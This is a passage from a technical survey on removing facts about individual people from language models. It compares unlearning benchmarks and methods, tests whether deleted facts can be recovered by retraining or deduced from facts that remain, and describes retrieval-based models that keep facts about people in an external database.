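| Method | Gaps | Questions | Adversarial | Neighbours | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 | 48.2 |
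| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| Training on false descriptions | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 59.3 |

Every method that makes the model forget more than a little about the person also damages neighbour facts. NPO makes the model forget more than gradient ascent does, but it also damages more neighbour facts. When Jin and colleagues restricted gradient ascent to small additions to the weights (LoRA), it damaged fewer neighbour facts but left most of the person's facts in place.

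The neighbour scores are weak evidence that a model stores Stephen King and his neighbours together, because the damage depends heavily on the method. Gradient ascent and training on false descriptions have the same average forget score, 41.9, but training on false descriptions causes three times as much loss on neighbour facts. The first method in the table only instructs the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person, and the neighbour score still falls by 35 points. This method changes no weights, so none of that loss can come from overlapping storage. The model is probably applying the instruction too broadly and withholding anything that seems connected to the person.

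Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by at most 2.1 points with these methods. This suggests a developer can suppress what a model knows about one celebrity without much harm to its knowledge of chemistry or law. Deleting many people at once is harder. Refusal training stayed stable, but with gradient ascent the model began to collapse when 30 people were deleted at once, and NPO could not make the model forget its targets while preserving the rest of what it knew.

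RWKU's main weakness is that the people in it are famous. Stephen King appears in so many of the texts a model has seen that it is unclear what forgetting him would mean, and people that famous rarely ask for deletion. Bushipaka and colleagues therefore prefer a dataset of little-known people from Wikipedia. They also point out that RWKU covers only things directly linked to the target, such as the person's birthplace and works. It does not test people who merely resemble the target, such as other novelists, or questions with the same wording about someone else.

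### Later scores on the same benchmark

Newer methods have mostly changed what the model is trained on. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) tests PURGE, which uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers and receives a reward of 1 for each answer that contains no names or terms from a forbidden list, and 0 otherwise. The paper's own variant replaces this reward with exp(−n/τ), where n is the number of forbidden mentions and τ sets how fast the reward falls, so an answer with one forbidden mention gets a higher reward than an answer with five.

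*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAGE, a method for building the missing list of facts. MAGE queries the model about a person many times and keeps the names and events that recur. It then queries the model about each of those in connection with the person, and repeats the process to build a network from the model's answers. It turns the links in this network into questions for the forget set. For Maria, it might start with her name, find Graz and Jonas, and reach her university through a question about Graz.

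The next table covers plain questions only, before and after deletion.

| Study | Model and method | Forget | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, gradient ascent | 47.4 → 14.3 | 61.4 → 51.7 |
| Jin and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, NPO | 47.4 → 16.9 | 61.4 → 53.6 |
| Zaradoukas and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, PURGE | 53.9 → 36.5 | 53.7 → 50.4 |
| Zaradoukas and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, graded reward | 53.9 → 38.2 | 53.7 → 49.5 |
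| Li and colleagues | Gradient ascent on MAGE's questions | 67.2 → 42.9 | 74.8 → 65.0 |
| Li and colleagues | NPO on MAGE's questions | 67.2 → 19.8 | 74.8 → 38.0 |

The starting scores differ between studies, partly because Zaradoukas and colleagues used only 20 people, so small differences mean little. None of the newer methods clearly avoids the trade-off. PURGE seems to do little harm to neighbours in this table, but its neighbour score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell from 60.4 to 45.8. The graded reward reached similar forgetting up to three times faster, which saves computation but doesn't separate the person any better.

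In Li and colleagues' results, deletion with NPO depended heavily on the list of questions used. With questions that the model wrote when simply asked about the person, the overall forget score did not fall (67.8 before, 68.4 after). With MAGE's questions, it fell to 33.0. That same deletion lowered the trivia score from 40.6 to 16.6, while the exam score barely changed, from 42.4 to 41.2. Trivia questions are full of names, so thoroughly deleting one famous person seems to have weakened the model's recall of many others.

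### People who appear often in the training data

For LLaMA3, refusal training cut the score on plain questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had mostly stopped answering questions about the person but could still complete sentences about them.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) studied this gap in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* by training four small models, of 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as everyone else's, in varied wording. The training data also included questions about half of the people, none of whom were in the groups due for deletion. After training, the models completed biographies almost perfectly and correctly answered about 80% of questions about people who had not appeared in the training questions.

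The researchers then deleted one attribute at a time, such as the employer, by training against questions and answers about it. With gradient ascent on the smallest model, scores on those questions fell below 20 out of 100 for both frequent and infrequent people. Biography completion scores fell much less and ended about 20 points higher for frequent people than for infrequent ones. A variant of NPO gave a similar pattern. After refusal training, completion scores stayed at 98 or above for both groups. The gap between answering and completion widened with model size, so larger models retained more of the facts even though fewer appeared in their answers.

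These models ended up much like the ones that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on fixed wording. This may be partly because Krishnan and colleagues used only questions for the deletion. Training against the biographies as well might have reduced completion. But that would not explain the effect of frequency, because both groups went through the same procedure.

The model also lost some knowledge of people outside the target groups. Its scores fell by about 25% on questions about them but only about 10% on their biographies, so much of what looked like lost knowledge was a weaker ability to answer questions.

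Krishnan and colleagues found the same effect of frequency in OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. They deleted facts about capitals, facts about who wrote particular books, and a mixed set of other facts. Facts that appear often in the data were harder to delete than facts that appear at least 100 times less often. For the common facts, the model sometimes stopped giving the answer but kept at least 99% of its original score when asked whether that same answer was true or false. Few of the facts tested are about people's lives, but if the pattern holds for those too, Maria should be easier to delete than Stephen King, which would help the people most likely to ask for deletion.

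### Removal or suppression

The simplest way to suppress a fact is to filter the model's output and leave the model itself unchanged. OpenAI offered this to a public figure whose wrong birth date it said it could not correct. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), the company would not erase the date either. It could block prompts containing his name, but only by also blocking all other information about him. (noyb's sentence is garbled, but this is evidently what it means.) The complainant later confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder.

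His case also shows a limit of deletion. ChatGPT may never have stored a birth date for him, since a model that lacks a date can still produce a plausible one. If so, there is nothing to delete, and the model would need to be trained to answer "I don't know." A filter on his name blocks much more than he asked for, but leaves all the facts about him in the weights.

When researchers do change the weights, they can check whether a fact is gone by asking about it in a different form, as with the fill-in-the-gap and true-or-false questions above, or by measuring how probable the model rates real text about the person. After refusal training, LLaMA3 rated passages about the deleted people no less probable than before.

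Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, count a fact as truly deleted only if the model is as unsure of the answer as one that never saw the fact. They use "obfuscation" to mean adding false facts that compete with the true one. They tested an obfuscation method called WHP+, which trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. After this training, the model said that the sixteenth-century historian Benedetto Varchi was born in New York. But when given five answers to choose from, it picked the right one about people like him 36.7% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance. It also answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question about them, including those where the correct answer was "no".

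Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give all the choices equal probability. For questions X about the target, it minimises

L = Σ KL(P_θ(c | X) ‖ uniform distribution over the choices c)

A second term keeps the answers about other people unchanged. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer 18.9% of the time, with nearly maximum uncertainty, and declined to answer 92.7% of open questions.

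This is better than WHP+, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The method trains on multiple-choice questions, so a flat result on more of them may be learned behavior. The researchers also adjusted the training until the model refused. On yes-or-no questions, the model still accepted true statements about the targets more often (78%) than false ones (58 to 66%), although the test included only 23 true statements. Multiple-choice accuracy on related facts that should survive fell from 76.7% to 63.2%, a larger loss than with WHP+. Sun and colleagues themselves think there is no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning.

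### Knowledge that comes back

A stricter test is to retrain the model briefly on related material, as Deeb and Roger did. Deleted facts often return.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) used data on dangerous biology to examine the directions along which a model's hidden states vary most when it reads the material to be forgotten. These directions carry common words and broad topics that the model also uses for harmless text. Existing deletion methods put 33 to 41% of the change examined into the 50 strongest directions, and retraining put 34% there. According to the paper, deleting along these directions harms general ability and is easy to reverse, because retraining repairs the same directions.

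Their method, RepSelect, weakens the strongest directions before each change to the weights. For the input a to a layer, it uses

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ) ⟨a, vᵢ⟩ vᵢ

where the vᵢ are the strongest directions, λᵢ is the strength of each, λ_min is the smallest of these strengths, and ⟨a, vᵢ⟩ is the amount of a that lies along vᵢ. If one direction is ten times as strong as the weakest on the list, the method removes 90% of a's component along it. The change then falls mostly on directions specific to the material to be forgotten.

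Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models and five datasets, one of them drawn from RWKU. They stopped each method at the same small loss of performance on ordinary text. After retraining, the probability of the deleted answers was still reduced 4 to 40 times as much with RepSelect as with the best alternative, and MMLU scores stayed within 1 to 2% of the original. They left out TOFU because researchers add its facts by fine-tuning shortly before deleting them, which may make the deletions look more durable than they are.

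This is some of the best evidence so far that part of a model's knowledge of people is separable in storage. If facts about people were stored only in directions the model needs for everything else, removing them with RepSelect should have damaged its general ability. But the researchers measured damage on general text and an exam, where results would hardly change if the model also lost a few facts about a deleted person's family or colleagues. The method would also need to do well on RWKU's neighbour probes, which are a harder test.

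Retraining can also make a deletion look worse than it was. If retraining restores Maria's birthplace, the model may deduce her citizenship from it, even if the deletion had removed her citizenship. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing unrelated facts. Sondej and colleagues kept the retraining facts separate from the test facts, but facts about a real person are seldom independent, so some of the recovery on RWKU may come from deduction.

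## Working out a deleted fact from the facts that remain

Even if a developer removes a fact completely from a model's weights, the remaining facts may be enough to work it out. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. If a developer deletes the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, the model still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Anyone who asks for those two facts can conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child.

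### Which facts have to go

Wu and colleagues treat the model's knowledge as a set K of triples and add a set R of rules for deducing facts from one another. RippleEdits uses similar rules to find what an edit should change. Here they show which facts would bring a deleted one back. The rule in the example is

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

Under one rule, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. The benchmark treats this rule as certain, although it fails when Y is X's stepchild. Applying the rules R to the facts K repeatedly until no new facts appear gives the deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R).

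Suppose a method that tries to delete a fact k removes a set of facts U from the model. It has deeply unlearned k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains. If k itself is gone but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning is superficial.

A method could meet this condition by wiping the whole model, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing all the facts in such a set blocks every deduction of k, but removing only some of them does not. Suppose a model holds ten facts, of which six concern jobs and birth years and the other four are:

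- T, the target: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- F: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- H: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- W: Xavier's wife is Camila.

If the only rules are the one above and one that derives H from W, then {T, F} and {T, H, W} are both minimal sets. Removing only T and H is not enough, because H can be derived again from W. A minimal set is therefore not necessarily the smallest one, and logic alone does not determine whether the model should forget Wyatt's father or the couple's marriage. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half the facts in their own dataset.

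### Recall and accuracy

Two scores measure how well a method does. Recall is the largest share of any minimal set U\* that the method has removed:

Recall = max over U\* of |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that same minimal set that the model keeps:

Accuracy = |(K \ U\*) \ U| / |K \ U\*|

Suppose a method removes T, H and two of the six biographical facts. It has removed one of the two facts in {T, F} and two of the three in {T, H, W}, so recall is the larger share, 2/3. The model keeps five of the seven facts outside {T, H, W}, so accuracy is 5/7, or about 0.71. The deletion has failed because W and F still imply T, and it has also removed two biographical facts unnecessarily.

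The target fact can still be deduced at any recall below 1. Every set of facts whose removal blocks the deduction contains a minimal set, so if the method has not removed a whole minimal set, the remaining facts still imply the target. Finding the best minimal set exactly can take too long, so Wu and colleagues sample many of them, and the true recall may be somewhat higher than the reported one.

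### Four methods on one invented family

Wu and colleagues' dataset, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 fictitious people in a family network of four generations. It has 400 family facts, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules, all for deducing family facts. They fine-tuned four models until the models had memorised the dataset, then deleted 55 family facts, one at a time.

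The tests covered gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that first overtrain a copy of the model on the target fact. The task vector method subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model's weights. Who's Harry Potter keeps the original weights and lowers the probability of any word that is more likely under the overtrained copy than under the original. The table gives accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

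| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, deleting a single fact also removed 23% of the facts that should have survived. Since 0.8 is less than 1, many of these deletions must have left the target deducible from the remaining facts. Gradient ascent could delete the target alone with hardly any loss of other facts.

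This is weaker evidence about storage than it looks, because the methods were trained only on the target, without information about which other facts supported it. They reached high recall by deleting more forcefully, which also damaged nearby facts. A method given the minimal set might remove it with far less damage. The damage was also uneven. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts, which resemble the targets more closely.

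The Llama models kept more facts than the two smaller models with every unlearning method except Who's Harry Potter. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts relate, but the effect of size can't be isolated by comparing four models from three families.

Two of the ten rules that Wu and colleagues print for the "child" relation wrongly count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child, which may distort some minimal sets. The rules also leave out some clues. Children in EDU-RELAT take their father's surname, so the name "Wyatt Ross" points to Xavier Ross. Deleting facts can't remove that clue, because the name is in the question.

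### Facts that models learned in ordinary training

Wu and colleagues invented their family because public databases had too many gaps. But like TOFU, their dataset may make deletions look more durable than they are. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, instead deleted 200 real facts that models already knew. They looked for remaining support as follows:

1. Start from the subject of the deleted fact and ask the changed model about candidate facts from YAGO3-10, a public collection of more than a million triples.
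2. Keep a candidate if the model answers "yes" with reasonable confidence. Confidence is measured by the entropy of its answer, −Σ p log₂ p over "yes", "no" and "unknown", which must not exceed 1.
3. Repeat from each newly reached entity, up to three steps from the start. The facts kept form the supporting subgraph.
4. Have a second language model, o4-mini, rate from 0 to 5 how strongly the subgraph implies the deleted fact, using nothing else.

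The final score is the average relative fall in this rating. For example, a deletion that lowers the rating from 5 to 3 scores 0.4.

In one case, deletion left a model with low confidence that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still linked the firm with Brookfield Office Properties, and still identified that company as the owner of Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two remaining facts. That inference is plausible but not certain, and a fixed set of rules would have missed it. A judge can accept such guesses too readily, though on 50 test cases o4-mini's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

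Counting such inferences lowered the measured success of deletion by at least 20% in most settings and by more than 30% in over half of them. The table shows some results for deletion by training on questions and answers. "Direct" is based only on the deleted fact, and "With inference" is based on the whole subgraph.

| Model | Method | Direct | With inference | Supporting facts kept | Neighbours unchanged |
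|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gradient ascent, all weights | 0.89 | 0.82 | 16% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gradient ascent, LoRA | 0.47 | 0.29 | 63% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient ascent, all weights | 0.80 | 0.62 | 27% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient ascent, LoRA | 0.15 | 0.10 | 31% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | NPO, LoRA | 0.69 | 0.59 | 6% | 94% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that methods that preserve most neighbour facts also tend to preserve the supporting facts, so the deleted fact can still be inferred. The Qwen rows fit this pattern. The last row does not, since NPO removed 94% of the supporting facts while changing only 6% of the neighbours. The neighbours in this test exclude the supporting facts, so the two groups don't have to survive or disappear together. When they do, the deletion method is probably too imprecise.

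In both studies, the reasoning happens outside the changed model. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead asked the changed model questions that require the deleted fact as an unstated step. For instance, a model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality may still name the continent his country is on. Their questions took six logical forms, including chaining facts together, eliminating alternatives, and rejecting a claim because its consequence is false.

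The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. After deletion with a task vector, Llama 3.1 8B lost 59% of its accuracy on direct questions and 64% on chains, but only 28% on reasoning back from a false consequence. After deletion with NPO, Qwen3-32B lost 59% of its accuracy on direct questions and 16% on elimination. A correct answer is not enough to tell whether the model deduced the fact or still had it stored, and elimination questions may give away part of the answer by narrowing the choices. Even so, testing only direct questions can make a deletion look more thorough than it is.

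### Protecting neighbours or blocking deductions

Blocking a deduction sometimes requires deleting facts that a model must keep to pass other tests. RWKU, for example, counts facts about closely connected people as neighbour facts, so losing the name of Wyatt's father counts as damage. Deep unlearning requires the model to lose either that fact or the marriage, though both are true and nobody asked to delete either. Better deletion methods cannot satisfy both requirements.

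A method can still limit the number of extra facts it deletes. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, developed DUMIC for this purpose. It searches for chains of facts that lead from the subject of the target to its object, then chooses which links to break. In the Harry Potter novels, two such chains connect the siblings Ron and Ginny Weasley, one through their father Arthur and one through their mother Molly. To hide that they are siblings, the model has to forget at least one fact from each chain. DUMIC picks the set C that solves

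minimise Σ c(t) over the facts t in C, so that C breaks every chain

where the cost c(t) is the model's confidence in the fact. Graph theorists call this a minimum cut. It favours deleting facts of which the model was less sure.

The experiments used two models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and 100 facts from the Harry Potter books that the models had learned in ordinary training. On the smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, deleting every supporting fact the search found removed 516 facts in addition to the 100 targets, while the minimum cut removed 136. The table gives results for NPO with a retain loss. The chain score is 1 if every supporting chain is broken and 0 if the model is as confident in the chains as it was before the deletion.

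| Model | Facts deleted | Chain score | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all support | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |

The neighbour column again leaves out the supporting facts, so it measures unintended damage and not the facts each method deleted on purpose. A smaller deletion reduces that damage too. Deleting all the support from Gemma with plain gradient ascent changed every neighbour answer and lowered the model's reasoning score to zero, but its score on a general exam only fell from 0.76 to 0.74. The deletion had probably broken the model's way of answering rather than erased everything it knew about the books.

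Part of the minimum cut's advantage comes from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on 236 sentences about the targets alone, as many as in the larger forget set, the chain score rose from 0.56 to 0.72. The rest of the rise, to 0.88, comes from choosing the right facts.

The cut also works only on chains that the search finds, and one missed chain can be enough to recover a fact. On Qwen, the search found 2,618 valid chains, while a reference graph built from the books yielded 3,197. The average chain score across five deletion methods fell from 0.92 for 100 targets to 0.73 for 200.

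### Testing only facts that reveal nothing

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) avoids the conflict by choosing which facts the model should keep. A retained fact must involve a different kind of relation from the deleted fact, and no path of three steps or fewer may lead from its object to the deleted fact's object. If the deleted fact is that Einstein won a particular prize, for example, his birthplace can stay in the test, but the place where he received the prize cannot.

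Under these conditions, deletion and preservation can both succeed. The paper's method, NEDS, applies NPO to the target while training the model to keep up to ten closely related facts. After NEDS, Llama 3 8B answered none of the multi-hop questions correctly, and its score on retained facts fell only from 0.73 to 0.70. Plain NPO did better on retained facts (0.94) but scored only 0.41 out of 1 for forgetting on multi-hop questions. On Mistral 7B, NEDS scored 0.999 for forgetting on multi-hop questions and 0.84 on retained facts, although the original Mistral already scored 0.58 for forgetting because it got so many of these questions wrong.

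This is evidence that a method can suppress an answer across several kinds of question without much harm to distant facts about the same subject. It offers little evidence on whether an outsider could deduce the answer. Dahal and colleagues score only the model's own replies, and the related facts that NEDS is designed to protect could be the ones from which someone would work out the target. They also note that NEDS prioritises deleting the target over preserving neighbouring facts when the two are not cleanly separated.

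Whether unlearning has failed when a deleted fact can still be deduced depends on the standard. Unlearning is usually judged against a model trained from scratch without the deleted texts. If Camila asks a developer to remove the texts about her, such a model may still learn from pages about Xavier that he is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. It would then fail the test for deep unlearning, which can therefore require more than removing a person's data.

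### Predicting what survives

If connected facts are easier to reconstruct, the number of connections might predict which facts survive a deletion. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with questions about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. Their framework, SKEB, builds a graph that links names appearing together in the source texts. Its main measure is

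Σ freq(n) · 0.85^hops(n)

where n runs over the names in a question, freq(n) is how often the question uses each one, and hops(n) is its distance in the graph from the nearest prominent figure. A question that names one prominent figure and one person two steps away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

Before deletion, models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered questions about better-connected facts correctly more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After deletion, the relationship depended on the method. With a version of Who's Harry Potter that retrains the model on generic answers, the correlations weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33. With gradient ascent and a penalty for changing other outputs, they became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts were less likely to survive. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts share weights with many others in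 the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

They also trained classifiers to predict whether a model would recall a fact. The best reached an AUC of 0.834 on held-out questions, meaning that it ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 83.4% of the time. Besides connections, it received the deletion method, model size, subject area and style of question. The data also included answers from models before any deletion, so knowing whether a deletion had taken place must have made prediction easier.

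The measure also reflects the wording of the question rather than the stored fact, since naming more people raises the score. When Shah and colleagues rewrote low-scoring questions to name more people or bills, recall after deletion with the Who's Harry Potter method rose from 0.11 to 0.69. The added names may have served as clues and caused some of that rise, but this cannot explain why the same change lowered recall from 0.13 to 0.04 after deletion with gradient ascent.

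### Phone numbers and family ties

This matters much less for a fact that no other fact implies. If no rule leads to k, its only minimal set is {k}, and superficial and deep unlearning are the same. Most of a phone number is like this. If a model forgets Maria Keller's number, someone who knows that she lives in Graz may guess the country and area codes but not the remaining digits, so protecting her neighbour facts does not reveal the full number.

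Such facts also suit the retraining test, because they cannot be deduced from the facts that remain. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes one such dataset, with randomly generated names and birth years.

Many private facts fall between these extremes. A mother's birth year narrows down her child's but doesn't determine it. A name and an employer are often enough to work out a work email address, and the model may still contain a deleted landline number as the number of someone else in the household. Dahal and colleagues argue that real deletion requests usually concern facts with links of this kind, such as employment and location, even for little-known people. They expect their method, NEDS, to work less well on isolated facts because it uses related facts to guide the deletion. This limit of NEDS doesn't show that isolated facts are harder to remove.

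Family ties are the hardest case because each one is also a fact about somebody else. To hide that Jonas is Maria's brother, a developer must at least delete the fact that Maria is his sister, and probably also who one sibling's parents are. Jonas may not have asked for this, and may want the model to keep describing his family correctly.

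## Training models that do not store facts about individuals

Deleting a person from a trained model is difficult partly because ordinary training stores facts about her in weights that also serve other purposes. Several research groups have therefore changed how they train models. Some try to keep facts about Maria Keller out of the weights, and others try to collect them in a part of the weights that a developer can switch off. If the resulting models lose little of their other abilities, that is good evidence that a model can use language and general knowledge without storing facts about individuals.

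### Looking facts up instead of memorising them

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to look facts up in a database. Researchers now call these models limited memory language models (LMLMs). The method has four steps.

1. GPT-4o marks the facts in a small sample of passages as triples. A smaller model learns to do the same and then annotates about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The result is a database of 54.6 million triples.
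2. A lookup goes into the text just before each marked value. "Maria Keller was born in Graz" becomes "Maria Keller was born in [Maria Keller, birthplace → Graz] Graz".
3. A new model trains on this text from the start, but the loss skips the value inside the brackets.
4. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the database entry that best matches the person and relation, and inserts its value. If no entry is similar enough, it inserts "unknown".

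The training loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_<t), summed over every token x_t except the returned values

The loss excludes the first "Graz", inside the brackets, and the marker that closes each lookup. The second "Graz", outside the brackets, still counts towards the loss, but the model can copy it from the lookup, so storing Maria's birthplace in its weights does little to reduce the loss.

Zhao and colleagues compared four LMLMs of 124 to 382 million parameters with ordinary models trained on the same text. When the LMLMs made their own lookups, their perplexity on new Wikipedia articles was on average 1.98 points lower than that of the ordinary models. It remained lower when the researchers included the queries in the calculation. In biographies written by the largest LMLM, 31.9% of the claims were correct, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which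 is about 18 times the LMLM's size.

On five tests of language understanding, the largest LMLM averaged 37.8% and the ordinary model 37.7%. Random guessing would score 30.7%, so the tests could not have shown a large drop in ability for models this small.

Zhao and colleagues ran the deletion test on the 200 invented authors from TOFU. They used Llama 3.2 1B rather than the models they had trained from scratch. They taught it to make lookups, then fine-tuned it on the invented authors with the returned values left out of the loss. Deleting the database entries for 5% of these authors was enough for the model to pass TOFU's test against a retrained model. Performance on everything else did not fall, whereas NPO reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

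This is a favourable case because Llama had never seen the authors before and the researchers assumed that the database contained everything about them. Llama's weights would already hold many facts about Stephen King, and deleting database entries would not remove them. This matters even more in *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026), which adds lookups to Qwen 3 models after ordinary training and makes 10% of the lookups fail during fine-tuning so that the model learns to fall back on its weights. The fallback is sensible for keeping answers up to date, but if a developer deleted Maria's entries, the model would answer with whatever its weights still contained about her.

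### Co-LMLM

Triples cannot express every fact, and a written query can easily miss the entry it needs. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) addresses both problems. Any short stretch of text that conveys a fact can now be a database entry. Instead of writing out a query, the model now produces a single marker, and a program compares the model's hidden state at that marker with a vector stored for each entry.

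To make this work, the researchers pair every marked fact with a written question that it answers. Training then minimises

−log [exp(f · q / τ) / Σ_k exp(f · q_k / τ)]

where f is the hidden state at the marker, q is the model's state for the matching question, the q_k are its states for all the questions in the batch, and τ is a constant. (A second term does the same with the roles of f and q reversed.) This pulls f towards the right question and away from the others. As in the earlier method, the loss for predicting text skips the facts themselves.

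Co-LMLM extracted about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, compared with 145 million for an improved version of the older method. It also works on general web text, which brought the database to 2.2 billion entries. A 360-million-parameter version trained on Wikipedia lowered perplexity on Simple English Wikipedia from 14.0 to 10.5. After training on web text, Co-LMLM answered 21.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a hard test of short factual answers, which is similar to GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

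Training this way did little harm to language understanding. The 360-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia averaged 40.6%, against 41.8% for the ordinary model. With web text, they scored 55.1% and 55.0% respectively.

Deleting entries from Co-LMLM's database again passed TOFU's test without loss of general ability, but a real person's entries are harder to find than in LMLM. An LMLM database lists Maria's facts under her name, while a Co-LMLM entry is a vector with a few words attached, such as "Graz", and a link to the source document. To delete her entries, a developer would first have to find every document that mentions her.

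After a person's fact is deleted, the system may also return someone else's. When Feldman and colleagues asked who wrote *Rage*, expecting Jonathan Kellerman, the database returned Bob Woodward, who wrote another book with that title. Similarly, if Maria Keller's birthplace were deleted, a question about it could return the birthplace of a different Maria Keller.

### What remains without the database

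Both groups also switched off the lookups, so the models had to answer from their weights. In the table, "Biographies" is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that were correct, and "Statements" is the percentage of factual sentences that the model completed correctly. The two groups graded biographies differently, so those scores can be compared only within a paper.

| Model | Test | Ordinary model | With database | Database off |
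|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382M | Biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| LMLM, 382M | Statements | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | Biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | Statements | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, web text | Biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, web text | Statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

Without its database, the LMLM still gets 74% of the ordinary model's score on factual statements, and the two Co-LMLMs get 59% and 66%. Both papers therefore go too far in concluding from the drop that the facts are in the database and not in the weights. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights.

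Part of the remaining score must be guesswork. One test sentence, "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", is meant to be completed with "actor", which a model could guess without having read about him. But the test could also miss facts that are stored but hard to reach, because these models have always trained with lookups, without having to state such facts unaided. The retraining test from research on unlearning would give better evidence.

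The biography scores are even harder to interpret. Without its database, Co-LMLM gets a larger share of its claims right than the ordinary model does, but this may be because it makes safer claims. The score doesn't measure how much a model knows about a person.

Some facts can still reach the weights because the annotation is imperfect. Feldman and colleagues checked 25 Wikipedia articles and found that their annotation had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If misses were independent, a fact about Napoleon that appears 1,000 times would be left unmasked about 26 times, in varied wording, and such repetition helps a model learn. A fact about Maria that appears five times would most likely be masked every time. Masking should therefore work better for obscure people than for famous ones.

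When Zhao and colleagues prepared the data for their annotator, they discarded lookups that the preceding text gave no reason to expect. Facts mentioned in passing are therefore more likely to stay in the text as ordinary words, which the model learns to predict. Triples also miss anything that a text only implies. If an article mentions that Maria's colleagues in Osaka teased her about her Styrian accent, it contains no birthplace to mask, but the accent suggests she comes from the region around Graz.

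The queries can also carry information, because an LMLM is trained to predict the names and relations in its lookups. Two LMLMs of different sizes were asked for a biography of Ko Itakura, a Japanese footballer, with a prompt that did not mention football. Both looked up his "Position" first and then his team. "Position" could mean a job, but a model may well learn which facts to look up for a particular person, and that choice reveals something about the person. For example, a lookup for Maria's date of death would suggest that she is dead even if the database returned nothing.

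Famous names are also part of the vocabulary of history and science. Masking Newton's birth date leaves "Newton's laws" in the text, and a model that could not predict that phrase would be worse at physics. Zhao and colleagues do not try to remove this kind of knowledge. They want the weights to store knowledge that applies across many contexts, such as the fact that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere, but not his mother's name or his birthplace.

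### Reserving part of the weights

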